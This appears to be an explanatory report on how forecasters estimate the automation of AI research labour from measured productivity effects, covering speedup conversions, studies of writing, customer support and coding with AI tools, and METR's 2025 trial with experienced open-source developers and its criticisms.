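# Estimating how much AI research labour can be automated from measured productivity effects

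## What is being estimated, and the steps from a trial to a forecast

Automating AI research means using AI systems to do work that researchers and engineers at AI laboratories would otherwise do. Forecasters of AI progress want to know how much of this work AI can do today and how much faster the field moves as a result. Direct measurements are rare and come mostly from the companies that build the systems. Many forecasters therefore start from the time people save on a task with AI, which is easier to observe, and use it to estimate the pace of the whole field. This takes several steps, each of which needs an assumption that the study measuring the time savings did not test.

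### What AI research labour consists of

Economists who study automation usually begin by breaking a job into tasks. For the United States they rely on O\*NET, a government database that lists the tasks in about 1,000 occupations, but its entries are too coarse for AI research. The entry closest to a researcher's job at a frontier laboratory (one that develops the most capable models) begins with analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which describes nearly everything the researcher does. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by three researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, proposes a finer list of more than sixty tasks in six categories. Envisioning's glossary entry on the proposal, *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), lists the categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate.

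A researcher chooses a question, designs an experiment to answer it, writes and debugs the code, runs the job on a cluster of chips, interprets the results and tells colleagues about them. Each of these steps is broader than it sounds. Running jobs, for instance, includes monitoring training runs for problems, keeping large clusters working and keeping the models used by the public available.

These activities take up very different amounts of time. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, spoke to eight researchers in companies, nonprofits and universities. Six stressed the importance of planning and forming hypotheses, but their descriptions suggested that this takes little time. All eight described coding and debugging as time-consuming, and it remained a core part of their work as they became more senior. A tool that speeds up only coding can therefore affect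 a large share of a researcher's hours without changing the brief decisions that determine whether the work is worth doing.

Labour is also only one of the inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines research effort as a combination of human researchers, AI systems working as researchers, and experimental compute, the computing power that runs research experiments. The AI researchers need their own computing power, called inference compute, which runs a model after it has been trained. To turn a better algorithm into a more capable model, a laboratory needs data and compute for final training runs as well.

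According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues collected, OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for the final training of models. According to another, researchers' salaries make up around a third of the cost of training a frontier model. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what laboratories spend on inference for research, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

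### Why forecasters turn to productivity studies

Much AI forecasting extrapolates past trends, and forecasters tend to choose trends that are easy to measure, such as the compute that goes into models or the length of the tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI objects that neither measure shows how close AI is to doing AI research. That research deserves special attention because it produces better AI. If AI systems could do all of it, progress might speed up enormously, a scenario known as an intelligence explosion.

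The figure matters well before that point. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI systems, published a note in which two of its researchers say they study how AI feeds back into AI research to forecast capabilities and to learn whether to expect an acceleration. When METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that the AI company Anthropic issued in February, it objected, among other things, that the company's argument overlooked a substantial acceleration of research before full automation.

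Public benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do, cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges. It says the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says this evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases.

Some of the releases are informative but measure something other than time saved. Epoch AI rated each task on its list from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Anthropic has applied this scale to its own work. In September 2026, *AI is now building AI* (Raj) reported that Anthropic's model, Claude,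 led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, and that no measured area had become fully autonomous. The 26% is not the share of research that no longer needs people. A laboratory could report 26% on this index with an automated fraction close to zero, if that fraction means the share of research tasks, weighted by the time they took before AI, that AI completes without human work.

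Companies also ask their staff how much more they get done with AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a gain of roughly 4× that Anthropic's staff reported in 2026, but think it is very likely an overestimate. Even so, expectations have risen a lot since 2024, when one of Owen's interviewees called a 20–50% productivity gain an extremely optimistic upper bound for the following five years. METR judged that a different Anthropic survey, in the February report, provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

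A laboratory could measure AI's effect on its researchers' productivity by choosing at random which researchers, or which of their projects, get to use AI, and publishing the results. None appears to have done so. In mid-September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues could list only self-reports and a count of merged code as evidence of this effect. They named a randomised trial as the data they would most like to have, and field experiments inside frontier laboratories as future work. Forecasters have meanwhile used results from people who were available to study, most of them programmers outside the frontier laboratories.

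### Trials, field experiments and observational studies

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI. They may instead randomise tasks, so that the same programmer uses AI for some tasks and not others. Either way, the two groups differ only by chance and by the use of AI, and the chance differences average out with enough people or tasks. The remaining difference estimates the effect of AI for those people, doing that work, with the tools available at the time. Randomisation does not guarantee that the effect would be the same for other people, work or tools.

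A field experiment randomly assigns AI access to people doing their ordinary jobs. Its results are closer to real work than those of a trial in which everyone completes the same exercise, but real work is harder to compare. People with AI may take on different projects, write longer programs, or pass more code to colleagues who then have to check it. An experimenter who counts finished pieces of work will pick up some of these changes and may mistake them for time saved on the original job.

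In an observational study, the researcher compares people who chose to use AI with people who did not, or the same firm before and after it bought AI software, without assigning anyone at random. Such studies can cover far more people over a longer period than randomised trials can. They are good at showing who uses AI and for what, but they are weak evidence of cause. If the most energetic programmers take up AI first, they will look more productive than their colleagues even if the AI does nothing for them. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. Staff surveys are even weaker evidence of cause, because respondents must guess how long their work would have taken without AI.

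Randomisation does not remove every selection effect. People who strongly dislike working without AI may refuse to join a trial that could take it away, and participants may withhold the tasks for which they most want its help. Random assignment still allows a fair comparison among the remaining tasks, but those tasks and the people doing them are no longer typical.

### Turning a change in time into a speedup

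Most trials report a percentage change in the time a task takes, while most forecasting models need a factor. The task speedup, $S$, is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI, so 2× means half the time. If the time changes by a fraction $c$, positive when the task takes longer, then

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + c}.$$

Three results from trials with programmers show where readers go wrong. Suppose in each case that the task takes 100 minutes without AI.

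- "19% longer" means 119 minutes with AI. The speedup is 100/119, or 0.84×, which is a slowdown. Subtracting 19% from 1 gives 0.81×, which is too low.
- "18% less time" means 82 minutes, and 100/82 is 1.22×. The tempting answer is 1.18×.
- "55.8% less time" means 44.2 minutes, for a speedup of 2.26×. Someone who reads it as "55.8% faster" and writes down 1.56× has lost more than half of the gain.

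The error grows with the effect because speedup does not rise linearly with time saved. Cutting the time by 80% gives a 5× speedup, cutting it by 90% gives 10×, and cutting it by 95% gives 20×. The ends of an uncertainty range need the same conversion, which reverses their order. If a trial is compatible with anything from 30% less time to 10% more, the speedup lies between 0.91× and 1.43×, with the 30% reduction giving the upper end.

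The word "faster" is ambiguous. "20% faster" can mean that a task takes 20% less time, which is a 1.25× speedup, or that a person completes 20% more tasks per hour, which is 1.2×. Confusing the two does little harm at this size, but "80% faster" is a 5× speedup on the first reading and 1.8× on the second.

### From a task speedup to the pace of progress

A correct task speedup is still three steps away from what a forecaster wants to know.

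| Quantity | Definition | Assumption the step adds |
|---|---|---|
| Task speedup | Time without AI divided by time with AI | The effect transfers from the people, tasks and tools in the study to AI research |
| Value uplift | Factor by which the value of a worker's output rises once they may rearrange their tasks around AI | The forecaster knows how the worker divides the week, and what the extra work is worth |
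| Labour replaced | 1 − 1/*U*, where *U* is the value uplift of an AI researcher at fixed compute | Greater output per researcher is equivalent to the same output from fewer researchers |
| Progress multiplier | Factor by which AI assistance speeds up AI progress as a whole | The forecaster knows how far progress depends on labour and how far on experimental compute |

How much value a speedup adds depends partly on how workers respond to it. When one kind of task becomes faster, people will do more of it, including jobs they previously thought not worth the trouble. Those extra jobs may be useful, but each is probably worth less than the earlier ones, because otherwise people would have done them already.

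For a person doing AI research with a fixed amount of compute, this value uplift is the researcher uplift, $U$. If $U$ is 1.25, eighty researchers with AI produce what a hundred produced without it, so AI has replaced 20% of the labour. If $U$ is 2, AI has replaced half. AI can replace labour in this sense without finishing any task alone. For example, a researcher who does every task in half the time with AI, but still works on all of them, has an uplift of 2 and an automated fraction of zero.

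Faster researchers do not make their experiments run faster, so the last step of the forecast, from labour to progress, can shrink a large number considerably. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They were asked to imagine a company where thirty digital copies replaced each employee and each copy thought thirty times as fast as a person, giving 900 times the cognitive labour. They guessed that AI progress might run 2 to 20 times faster. Most named the time that experiments take to run as the main constraint, although several thought that abundant labour would waste less compute on bugs and badly chosen experiments. These are guesses about an imaginary company, made in March 2024 by five people from the interviewers' professional networks, so they cannot establish the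 size of the effect. But if even the highest guess is right, a forecaster who assumed that progress rises in proportion to labour would overestimate the speed-up by a factor of 45.

The same difficulty appears in a single researcher's week. Suppose she works forty hours and spends half of them coding. With AI she codes eight times as fast, counting the time she spends checking what the AI wrote. Everything else takes as long as before, including choosing questions, designing experiments, waiting for results, interpreting them and talking to colleagues. The factor of eight is invented but not outlandish. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose roughly 8× between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, although this measures output, not task speedup.

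The researcher's coding used to take twenty hours a week and now takes two and a half. She could use the saved time to write more code, if there is more worth writing, or to think harder about which experiment to run, where the AI doesn't help her. Her colleagues may have to review whatever she produces, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the constraint at Anthropic. One person might credit her with the output of eight researchers, and another might say that AI has taken over nearly half her job. How much more is her week's research worth than before, what share of a researcher's labour has the AI replaced, and how much sooner will her laboratory have its next model?

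## Measured effects of AI on writing, customer support and everyday coding

Forecasters most often take their speedup estimates from studies of professionals writing short documents, customer support agents, and programmers at ordinary software firms. Economists rely on the same few studies, and Daron Acemoglu used some of them to estimate AI's effect on the whole economy. The best known all used systems from before 2025, so their results don't measure the effects of current ones. Studies from 2026 follow programmers who use coding agents, which edit and test code themselves, and some of these studies check how much of the extra code ends up in finished software.

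### Experiments with earlier systems

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations, with an incentive to do them well. A random half could use ChatGPT, which was then a few months old. This group took 40% less time, a task speedup of 1.67×, and MIT News reports that quality, as rated by independent evaluators, rose by 18%. Some participants said the tasks resembled writing they had done in their jobs, but an online experiment cannot easily reproduce what a professional knows about a particular client, and a chatbot is least useful where the work depends on such knowledge.

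In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,179 customer support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant for conversations with customers. According to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review, agents with the assistant became more productive and resolved problems better, customers were more satisfied and fewer agents quit. The study measured issues resolved, which depends on the customers as well as on the agent's speed.

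In a much smaller exercise, described in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked developers to write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests from web browsers, as quickly as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as the programmer typed, finished in 55.8% less time than those without it. Several of the researchers worked for GitHub, which sells Copilot, or for its owner, Microsoft. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, says the two-hour exercise had 95 participants and produced the most repeated productivity figure in the literature it covers.

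Wiles and Horton, writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2024), a US policy organisation, point out that researchers design the tasks in such laboratory experiments, and that the model can often do the whole task with little or no help from the worker. The 2.26× speedup implied by Peng and colleagues' result is therefore a poor guide to work in which the programmer must first understand a large existing program.

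*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) uses data from real work at Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer. Each company gave a random subset of its developers access to Copilot before the rest. According to MIT Sloan, the companies designed and ran these experiments, and the economists analysed the data afterwards. Across all 4,867 developers, access to Copilot raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%. The results varied between the companies. Although the article is dated 2026, the developers used the early version of Copilot, which only completed code.

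*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that Google ran in the summer of 2024, in which 96 of its full-time software engineers did a complex task typical of work at a large company. The three AI features tested cut the time the task took by about 21%. This is at the low end of the range that *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives for randomised trials with programmers. Paradis and colleagues warned against assuming that the effect would be the same size outside the laboratory, with other tools or at a later date.

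### Why the percentages cannot be averaged

He and colleagues summarise the three programming results as "speedups of 21–56%", but the 21% and 56% are reductions in time, while the 26% from Cui and colleagues is an increase in output.

| Study | Outcome | Reported change | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | Time per writing task | 40% less | 1.67× |
| Peng and colleagues | Time to write one server | 55.8% less | 2.26× |
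| Paradis and colleagues | Time to finish one complex task | about 21% less | 1.27× |
| Cui and colleagues | Completed tasks per developer | 26% more | 1.26× |

Google's 21% reduction in task time and the three companies' 26% increase in completed tasks are almost the same effect when both are converted to productivity factors, about 1.27 and 1.26. Averaging the raw percentages treats them as different effects.

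Even when converted to the same units, these results measure different things. Peng and colleagues timed a single stretch of programming. A count of the tasks a developer completes over several weeks also reflects time spent in meetings, waiting and everything else that Copilot didn't affect. A tool that doubles the speed of coding could therefore raise the weekly count by only a quarter. Task counts also depend on what the company counts as a task. Software firms usually count pull requests, which are packages of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review before they become part of the product. A pull request can be anything from a spelling fix to a major feature.

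The professionals in Noy and Zhang's study produced almost twice as much value per hour (1.67 × 1.18) only if a text with an 18% higher grade was worth 18% more to whoever ordered it. Nothing in the graders' scale supports that assumption.

Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the research on coding assistants and counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes. A typical study used about five, so any average across these studies depends heavily on which measures it includes. The same is true of the 15–50% range of estimates that Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, quote from another review. That range covers fields from law to customer support, and most of the estimates are for chatbots and code completion, which predate agents.

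### Whether novices or experts gain more

Most early studies found that AI helps weaker workers more. In their working paper, Noy and Zhang report that ChatGPT narrowed the gap between participants because people with less ability gained most. In customer support, newer and less skilled agents improved a lot, while the assistant did little for the most skilled. The Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* reports the same pattern for software developers and support agents. At the three companies that Cui and colleagues studied, less experienced developers were also more likely to adopt Copilot.

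Noy and Zhang's explanation is that ChatGPT mostly replaced effort rather than adding to skill. People spent less time on rough drafts and more on ideas and editing. If everyone can get a competent draft in seconds, weak writers start from something better than they would have written, while strong writers save little more than typing time.

This explanation holds only if the user can tell whether the draft is good. A programmer who cannot spot the error in plausible code may lose more time than she saves, and the evidence from programming is mixed. In Google's trial, the engineers who spent more hours a day on code were faster with AI. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to spot AI-written functions in more than 30 million code contributions by 160,000 developers. They estimate that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United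 States and that this raised developers' output by 3.6%. The gains went to experienced developers, while those early in their careers showed no significant benefit. A study by He and colleagues, with data running into 2026, found no significant difference between junior and senior engineers.

Some of the gains among weaker workers may look larger because they are expressed as percentages. Demirer and colleagues divided developers into quarters by how many commits (sets of related changes recorded together) they made before adopting AI. With coding agents that work alongside the programmer, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter and by 62% in the most active. But the least active had averaged 0.4 commits a week and the most active 20.7, so the least active gained roughly one commit a week and the most active thirteen. Inactive developers are also not necessarily inexperienced. At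 the company that He and colleagues studied, the largest percentage gain, 86%, went to managers, many of whom had written little code before.

A forecaster cannot lower an average effect by a standard amount to estimate the effect for expert researchers. The estimate would need to be lowered for short texts written with ChatGPT, but it might need to be raised for code that needs expert checking.

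### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double their productivity, measured by merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. A study by He and colleagues uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The developers used Cursor and Claude Code, two tools with coding agents, and the company did not limit their AI spending.

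The company reached its target in the tenth month. Developers who were active in a given month had averaged 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 and averaged 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Much else changed at the company over that period, however. To isolate the part due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer with his or her own earlier record, and with colleagues in the same month. In simplified form, their preferred model is

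$$\log y_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta_1 A_{it} + \beta_2 \log(1 + C_{i,t-1}) + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the number of pull requests by developer $i$ in month $t$. $\alpha_i$ captures how productive the developer usually is, and $\delta_t$ captures whatever affected everyone that month, such as a holiday or pressure from management. $A_{it}$ equals 1 in months when the developer uses AI, and $C_{i,t-1}$ is the number of lines the AI had written for that developer by the end of the previous month. The last term is the unexplained remainder. Starting to use AI raised output by about 12%. Adding the gain from accumulated use brings the total effect to 1.46×, the main estimate of He and colleagues.

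The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and productive developers accumulate AI-written code faster simply because they produce more code. The researchers also tried two methods that compare each adopter only with people who had not yet adopted AI. With these methods, the estimated average effect of adoption fell from 1.42× to between 1.14× and 1.18×, and neither lower estimate was statistically significant at the usual threshold. They argue that the methods understate an effect that grows with use, because the methods treat the steep rise of early 2026 as a general change over time rather than an effect of AI.

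The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, although a public target gives people a reason to game it, most simply by splitting work into smaller pieces. The number of pull requests that added features or fixed bugs also rose faster than the total. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But He and colleagues acknowledge that none of these checks measures what the added code accomplished, and they could not tell whether the extra bug fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

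Much of the burden fell on reviewers. The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, partly because its workforce grew, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The company coped mainly by having AI review the code. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to acceptance than other pull requests of similar size by the same developers.

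The company did not have to undo changes more often, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. A controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues (2026) also found that later developers had no more trouble extending code written with AI than code written without it. Slower damage, such as design faults that surface a year later, would not yet appear in either set of results.

Other studies of working programmers report anything from a slowdown to gains of a similar size. Heilman and colleagues (2026), cited by He and colleagues, found that Microsoft engineers produced about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most, though engineers might use more AI because they are busy. A study in the public sector found no significant change, and METR's 2025 trial found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI. He and colleagues suggest that the results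 differ partly because the studies varied in length and in the age of the code. At the company they studied, the gain was 44% in projects started since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. They regard their result as an upper bound for the industry because the company was unusually keen on AI and had many new projects.

### From written code to released software

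Demirer and colleagues followed the extra work further, to the release of software for others to use. For each of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code, they identified when the developer first adopted an AI tool. They matched each one with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because developers from the same period might have been using AI without leaving a trace. The table gives the change in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The column for autonomous agents, which take an assignment and return a finished pull request, counts only the agents' own contributions.

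| Outcome | Code completion (2022) | Interactive agents (2025) | Autonomous agents (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not estimated |

The effect shrinks sharply between writing code and releasing software, though not at every step. The paper's best-known comparison, 180% more commits but only 30% more releases, adds up the columns, which combines effects on people who adopted code completion in 2022 with effects on a different and much less active group who adopted agents in 2025. The 30% also excludes anything autonomous agents contributed to releases, because they cannot publish releases themselves. The column for interactive agents gives a cleaner comparison and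 still shows a wide gap, with 109% more commits but 20% more releases.

Even the 20% depends heavily on one tool. Releases rose by 29% among developers who adopted Claude Code, but by only 1% with GitHub's interactive agent and by close to zero with OpenAI's Codex. The last two estimates are too imprecise to exclude a moderate gain or loss. Developers who chose Claude Code may also have differed from those who chose the other tools. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) similarly objects that earlier comparisons of coding agents mix the effects of the model, the tool and the user.

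Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model in which every stage of production combines material from the stage before with fresh human effort. If AI multiplies output at one stage by $G_{s-1}$ and human effort at the next stage stays the same, output there rises by the factor

$$G_s = \left[\theta\, G_{s-1}^{\,\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}.$$

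$\theta$ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when it receives 1% more material. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily extra material can replace human effort. If $\sigma$ is 0, the two must be used in fixed proportions. The results for code completion fit best with $\theta = 0.75$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, so $\rho = -3$.

Code completion multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Putting that into the formula gives 1.54× for files (1.51× measured). Repeating the step gives 1.30× for commits (1.36× measured), 1.19× for pull requests (1.11× measured), 1.13× for projects (1.14× measured) and 1.09× for releases (1.10× measured). With these parameters, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the number of files by only 59%, because people would still have to assemble and check them.

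Demirer and colleagues chose two parameters to match five numbers, so the close fit is weaker evidence for the model than it may seem. They also assumed that both parameters are the same at every stage and that people do not move their effort to wherever work piles up, although real developers surely do. They call the model highly stylised and do not claim to have identified the true production process. The model works less well for agents. Interactive agents raised files, commits and pull requests by much more than it predicts for a tool that only writes lines of code, which suggests that agents also help with later stages. If so, the gap between the effects on code and on releases should narrow as the tools improve.

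The gap could also have causes other than human bottlenecks. Agents tend to write long-winded code, which inflates the count of lines without changing what the software does. A developer may put more into each release instead of releasing more often, which a count of releases would miss. Software also takes time to finish, and the effect on releases built up gradually after adoption. Each of these would make the true gap in useful output smaller than the table suggests, though none rules out a review bottleneck, which He and colleagues observed directly.

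Developers are also likely to try a new tool just as they begin a burst of work, which would make any tool look effective. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect, while Docker, a tool for packaging software, left commits 23% higher. Because Docker may itself increase commits, they treat 23% as an upper limit on the bias. Bias of that size could explain about a fifth of the 109% effect measured for interactive agents, but nearly two-thirds of the 36% effect for code completion.

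### Whether anyone uses the extra software

App store data provide a check that does not depend on matching developers. Apple's store gained between about 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 until early 2025, and close to 100,000 a month by April 2026. The number of new Chrome extensions also rose sharply, and the number of new apps on Google's store recovered somewhat from a long decline. But the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not increase. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

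The additional apps may be worse. When programming takes less work, it becomes worthwhile to publish ideas that developers would once have dropped, and an AI that writes the code does not test the product or adapt it to what customers want. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, quotes Demirer as saying that some bottlenecks are technical and mechanical tasks that people must do because AI is not good at them.

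But weak demand could produce the same figures even if the new apps were as good as the old ones. People have limited time for apps, and few apps can rank near the top of search results. The data also end barely a year after agents came into wide use, and a successful app may take longer than that to find its users. Demirer and colleagues say they cannot distinguish poor quality from these consumer-side obstacles. Their data also exclude most software that companies write for internal use, which doesn't depend on app stores.

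The two large 2026 studies differ on why the effect of agents grows over time. He et al. found that output rose as developers gained experience with the tools, but could not separate this from the arrival of better models. Demirer et al. studied people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks. The effect on their commits held steady for months, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so Demirer et al. attribute most of the increase to the new model. Forecasts that each new model will raise productivity further depend on this explanation being right. If practice matters more, the gains should level off once most developers have had a year or so to learn.

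## Trials with experienced developers, and why they became hard to run

METR avoided inflated pull request counts in a trial from February to June 2025. Developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it, and METR then compared how long the tasks took. The participants were experts working on large programs they knew well, so they resembled engineers at a frontier laboratory more than most earlier volunteers did. METR tried to repeat the trial later that year with better tools, but by then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

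### How METR ran the first trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

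Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix, and split any that would take more than two hours. The developer then estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. After these estimates, a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was, developers could use any AI tool or none; otherwise, they could search the web but not use generative AI. When using AI, most chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were close to the best models available at the time. Developers recorded their screens and reported the time they spent on each task, including any changes reviewers later requested.

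The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with the model

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta A_i + \delta \log F_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad c = e^{\beta} - 1.$$

$T_i$ is the time that task $i$ took, and $A_i$ equals 1 if AI was allowed. $F_i$ is the developer's own forecast of the time without AI, used as a measure of difficulty. As before, the last term is the remainder and $c$ is the fractional change in time. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), which is a task speedup of 0.84× (0.72× to 0.98×).

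Before adjustment for difficulty, the average times differ by 34%, partly because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. Developers had expected them to take 116 minutes without AI, against 106 minutes for the other tasks. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalysed METR's public data and found a slowdown of 19% or 24% after adjustment, depending on the kind of average. A regression on the logarithm of time estimates the typical proportional change, so a ten-minute task counts as much as a two-hour one. A ratio of total hours gives long tasks more weight, which is closer to what a forecaster needs to know about labour. The two measures can have opposite signs. In an example Lijo invented, AI makes the typical task take 10.5% longer but cuts total hours by 10.4%.

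AI may have sped up most of the tasks even though it slowed developers down on average. Each developer did each task only once, either with or without AI, so nobody knows how long it would have taken under the other condition. According to Lijo, the data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

### The gap between believed and measured speedup

Before random assignment, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result, and paid them more for accurate answers. The economists expected a cut of 39% and the machine learning experts 38%. The developers' final belief corresponds to a speedup of 1.25×, about one and a half times the measured 0.84×.

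This gap is firmer evidence than the slowdown itself. The interval for the slowdown comes within two percentage points of no effect, but even that end is far from a 20% saving. The developers could tell which tasks would take longer, as their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it was not, but they were wrong about how AI changed those times.

The developers may have mistaken ease for speed. Some told Becker and colleagues that work with AI took less effort, and 69% of the group kept using Cursor after the trial. A developer who feels less tired could easily conclude that she worked faster. But others noticed no difference in effort.

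*Vibe Coding* describes a similar gap across the literature, with about seventy percentage points between the highest gains, which users and vendors reported, and the lowest effects, which were measured independently. Because METR's trial and Anthropic's study of its own staff used comparable models, the review attributes the difference between their results to the method of measurement alone. This goes too far, since the two groups also did different work on different code. METR's trial by itself is better evidence of bias in self-reports, because its self-reports and recorded times come from the same people. But it doesn't justify dividing every self-report by one and a half, since that factor comes from 16 people using early-2025 tools, and there is no reason to expect the same error from people who have since used agents every day for a year.

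### Why AI may have slowed the developers down

The developers were free not to use AI, so they could have avoided a slowdown if they had noticed it. Becker and colleagues therefore list overoptimism about AI as one of five likely contributors to the slowdown. The other four are the developers' familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, the AI's unreliability, and its lack of information about each project's unwritten conventions. Becker and colleagues considered 20 factors in the first version of the paper and list 21 in a later version, where five again appear to play a role.

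The slowdown was larger on kinds of task the developers had done often and on tasks they could complete from memory. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes Cursor's AI generated. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the result and writing the code by hand. Another explained that a particular line had to stay so that the program would still work with older data, but the model had no access to that information.

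The researchers also labelled 84 hours of usable screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They instead spent time writing prompts, checking and cleaning up AI output (about 9% of their time) and waiting for it (4%). They were also idle somewhat more often.

Becker and colleagues call this evidence speculative, because the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably. If the explanation is right, AI should help more with new projects and unfamiliar code. The larger gains that He and colleagues later found in newer projects fit this prediction, although the tools had also improved by then.

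### Criticisms of the first trial

The most common objection was that the developers lacked practice with Cursor, which only 44% had used before. *On METR's AI Coding RCT*, a commentary on the trial, calls this by far the strongest counterargument. In the comments, someone who had advised METR on the paper's statistics replied that 14 of the 16 developers rated themselves average or better Cursor users by the end. The forecasters had also predicted that AI would save a lot of time, even though METR told them that only 25% of the developers had used Cursor. Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. The skill may take longer than that to acquire, since the one developer with more experience was faster with AI, but a single developer is too few to tell.

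Ruben Bloom, a participant in METR's first trial, wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. He also left out large, open-ended work because it was hard to define in advance, even though AI might have helped more there. METR's two-hour limit excluded long tasks. The first trial therefore already had some of the selection effect that later undermined the second. Most of the work took place in February and March 2025. Bloom found a slowdown plausible for the tasks and models in the trial, but much harder to believe for the models released in the following months.

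Other readers objected that hourly pay rewards slow work. Becker and colleagues argue that paying per task would have tempted developers to split tasks up or lower their standards. Hourly pay also rewards slow work whether or not AI is allowed, so it would bias the comparison only if AI gave people more opportunity to dawdle. Bloom admitted that in his ordinary work he often looked at social media while a prompt was running and stayed there long after it had finished, though he did this less during the trial. If people do this in their normal jobs too, the lost time is part of the tool's effect on productivity, and a trial should count it.

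The usual analysis of a randomised trial assumes that only the assignment of a task affects its result. Recht (2025), in *Are Developers Finally Out of a Job*, argues that this was not true here. For example, a developer who learns how part of the program works while fixing one bug with AI may then fix the next bug faster without it. The developers also chose the order of their tasks and sometimes worked on several at once. Becker and colleagues heard of nobody who saved the tasks without AI for their most energetic hours, but could not rule it out. These effects could push the estimate in either direction. They also make the interval less trustworthy, because it treats the 246 tasks as independent although they came from only 16 people. An interval that allowed for this might well include zero.

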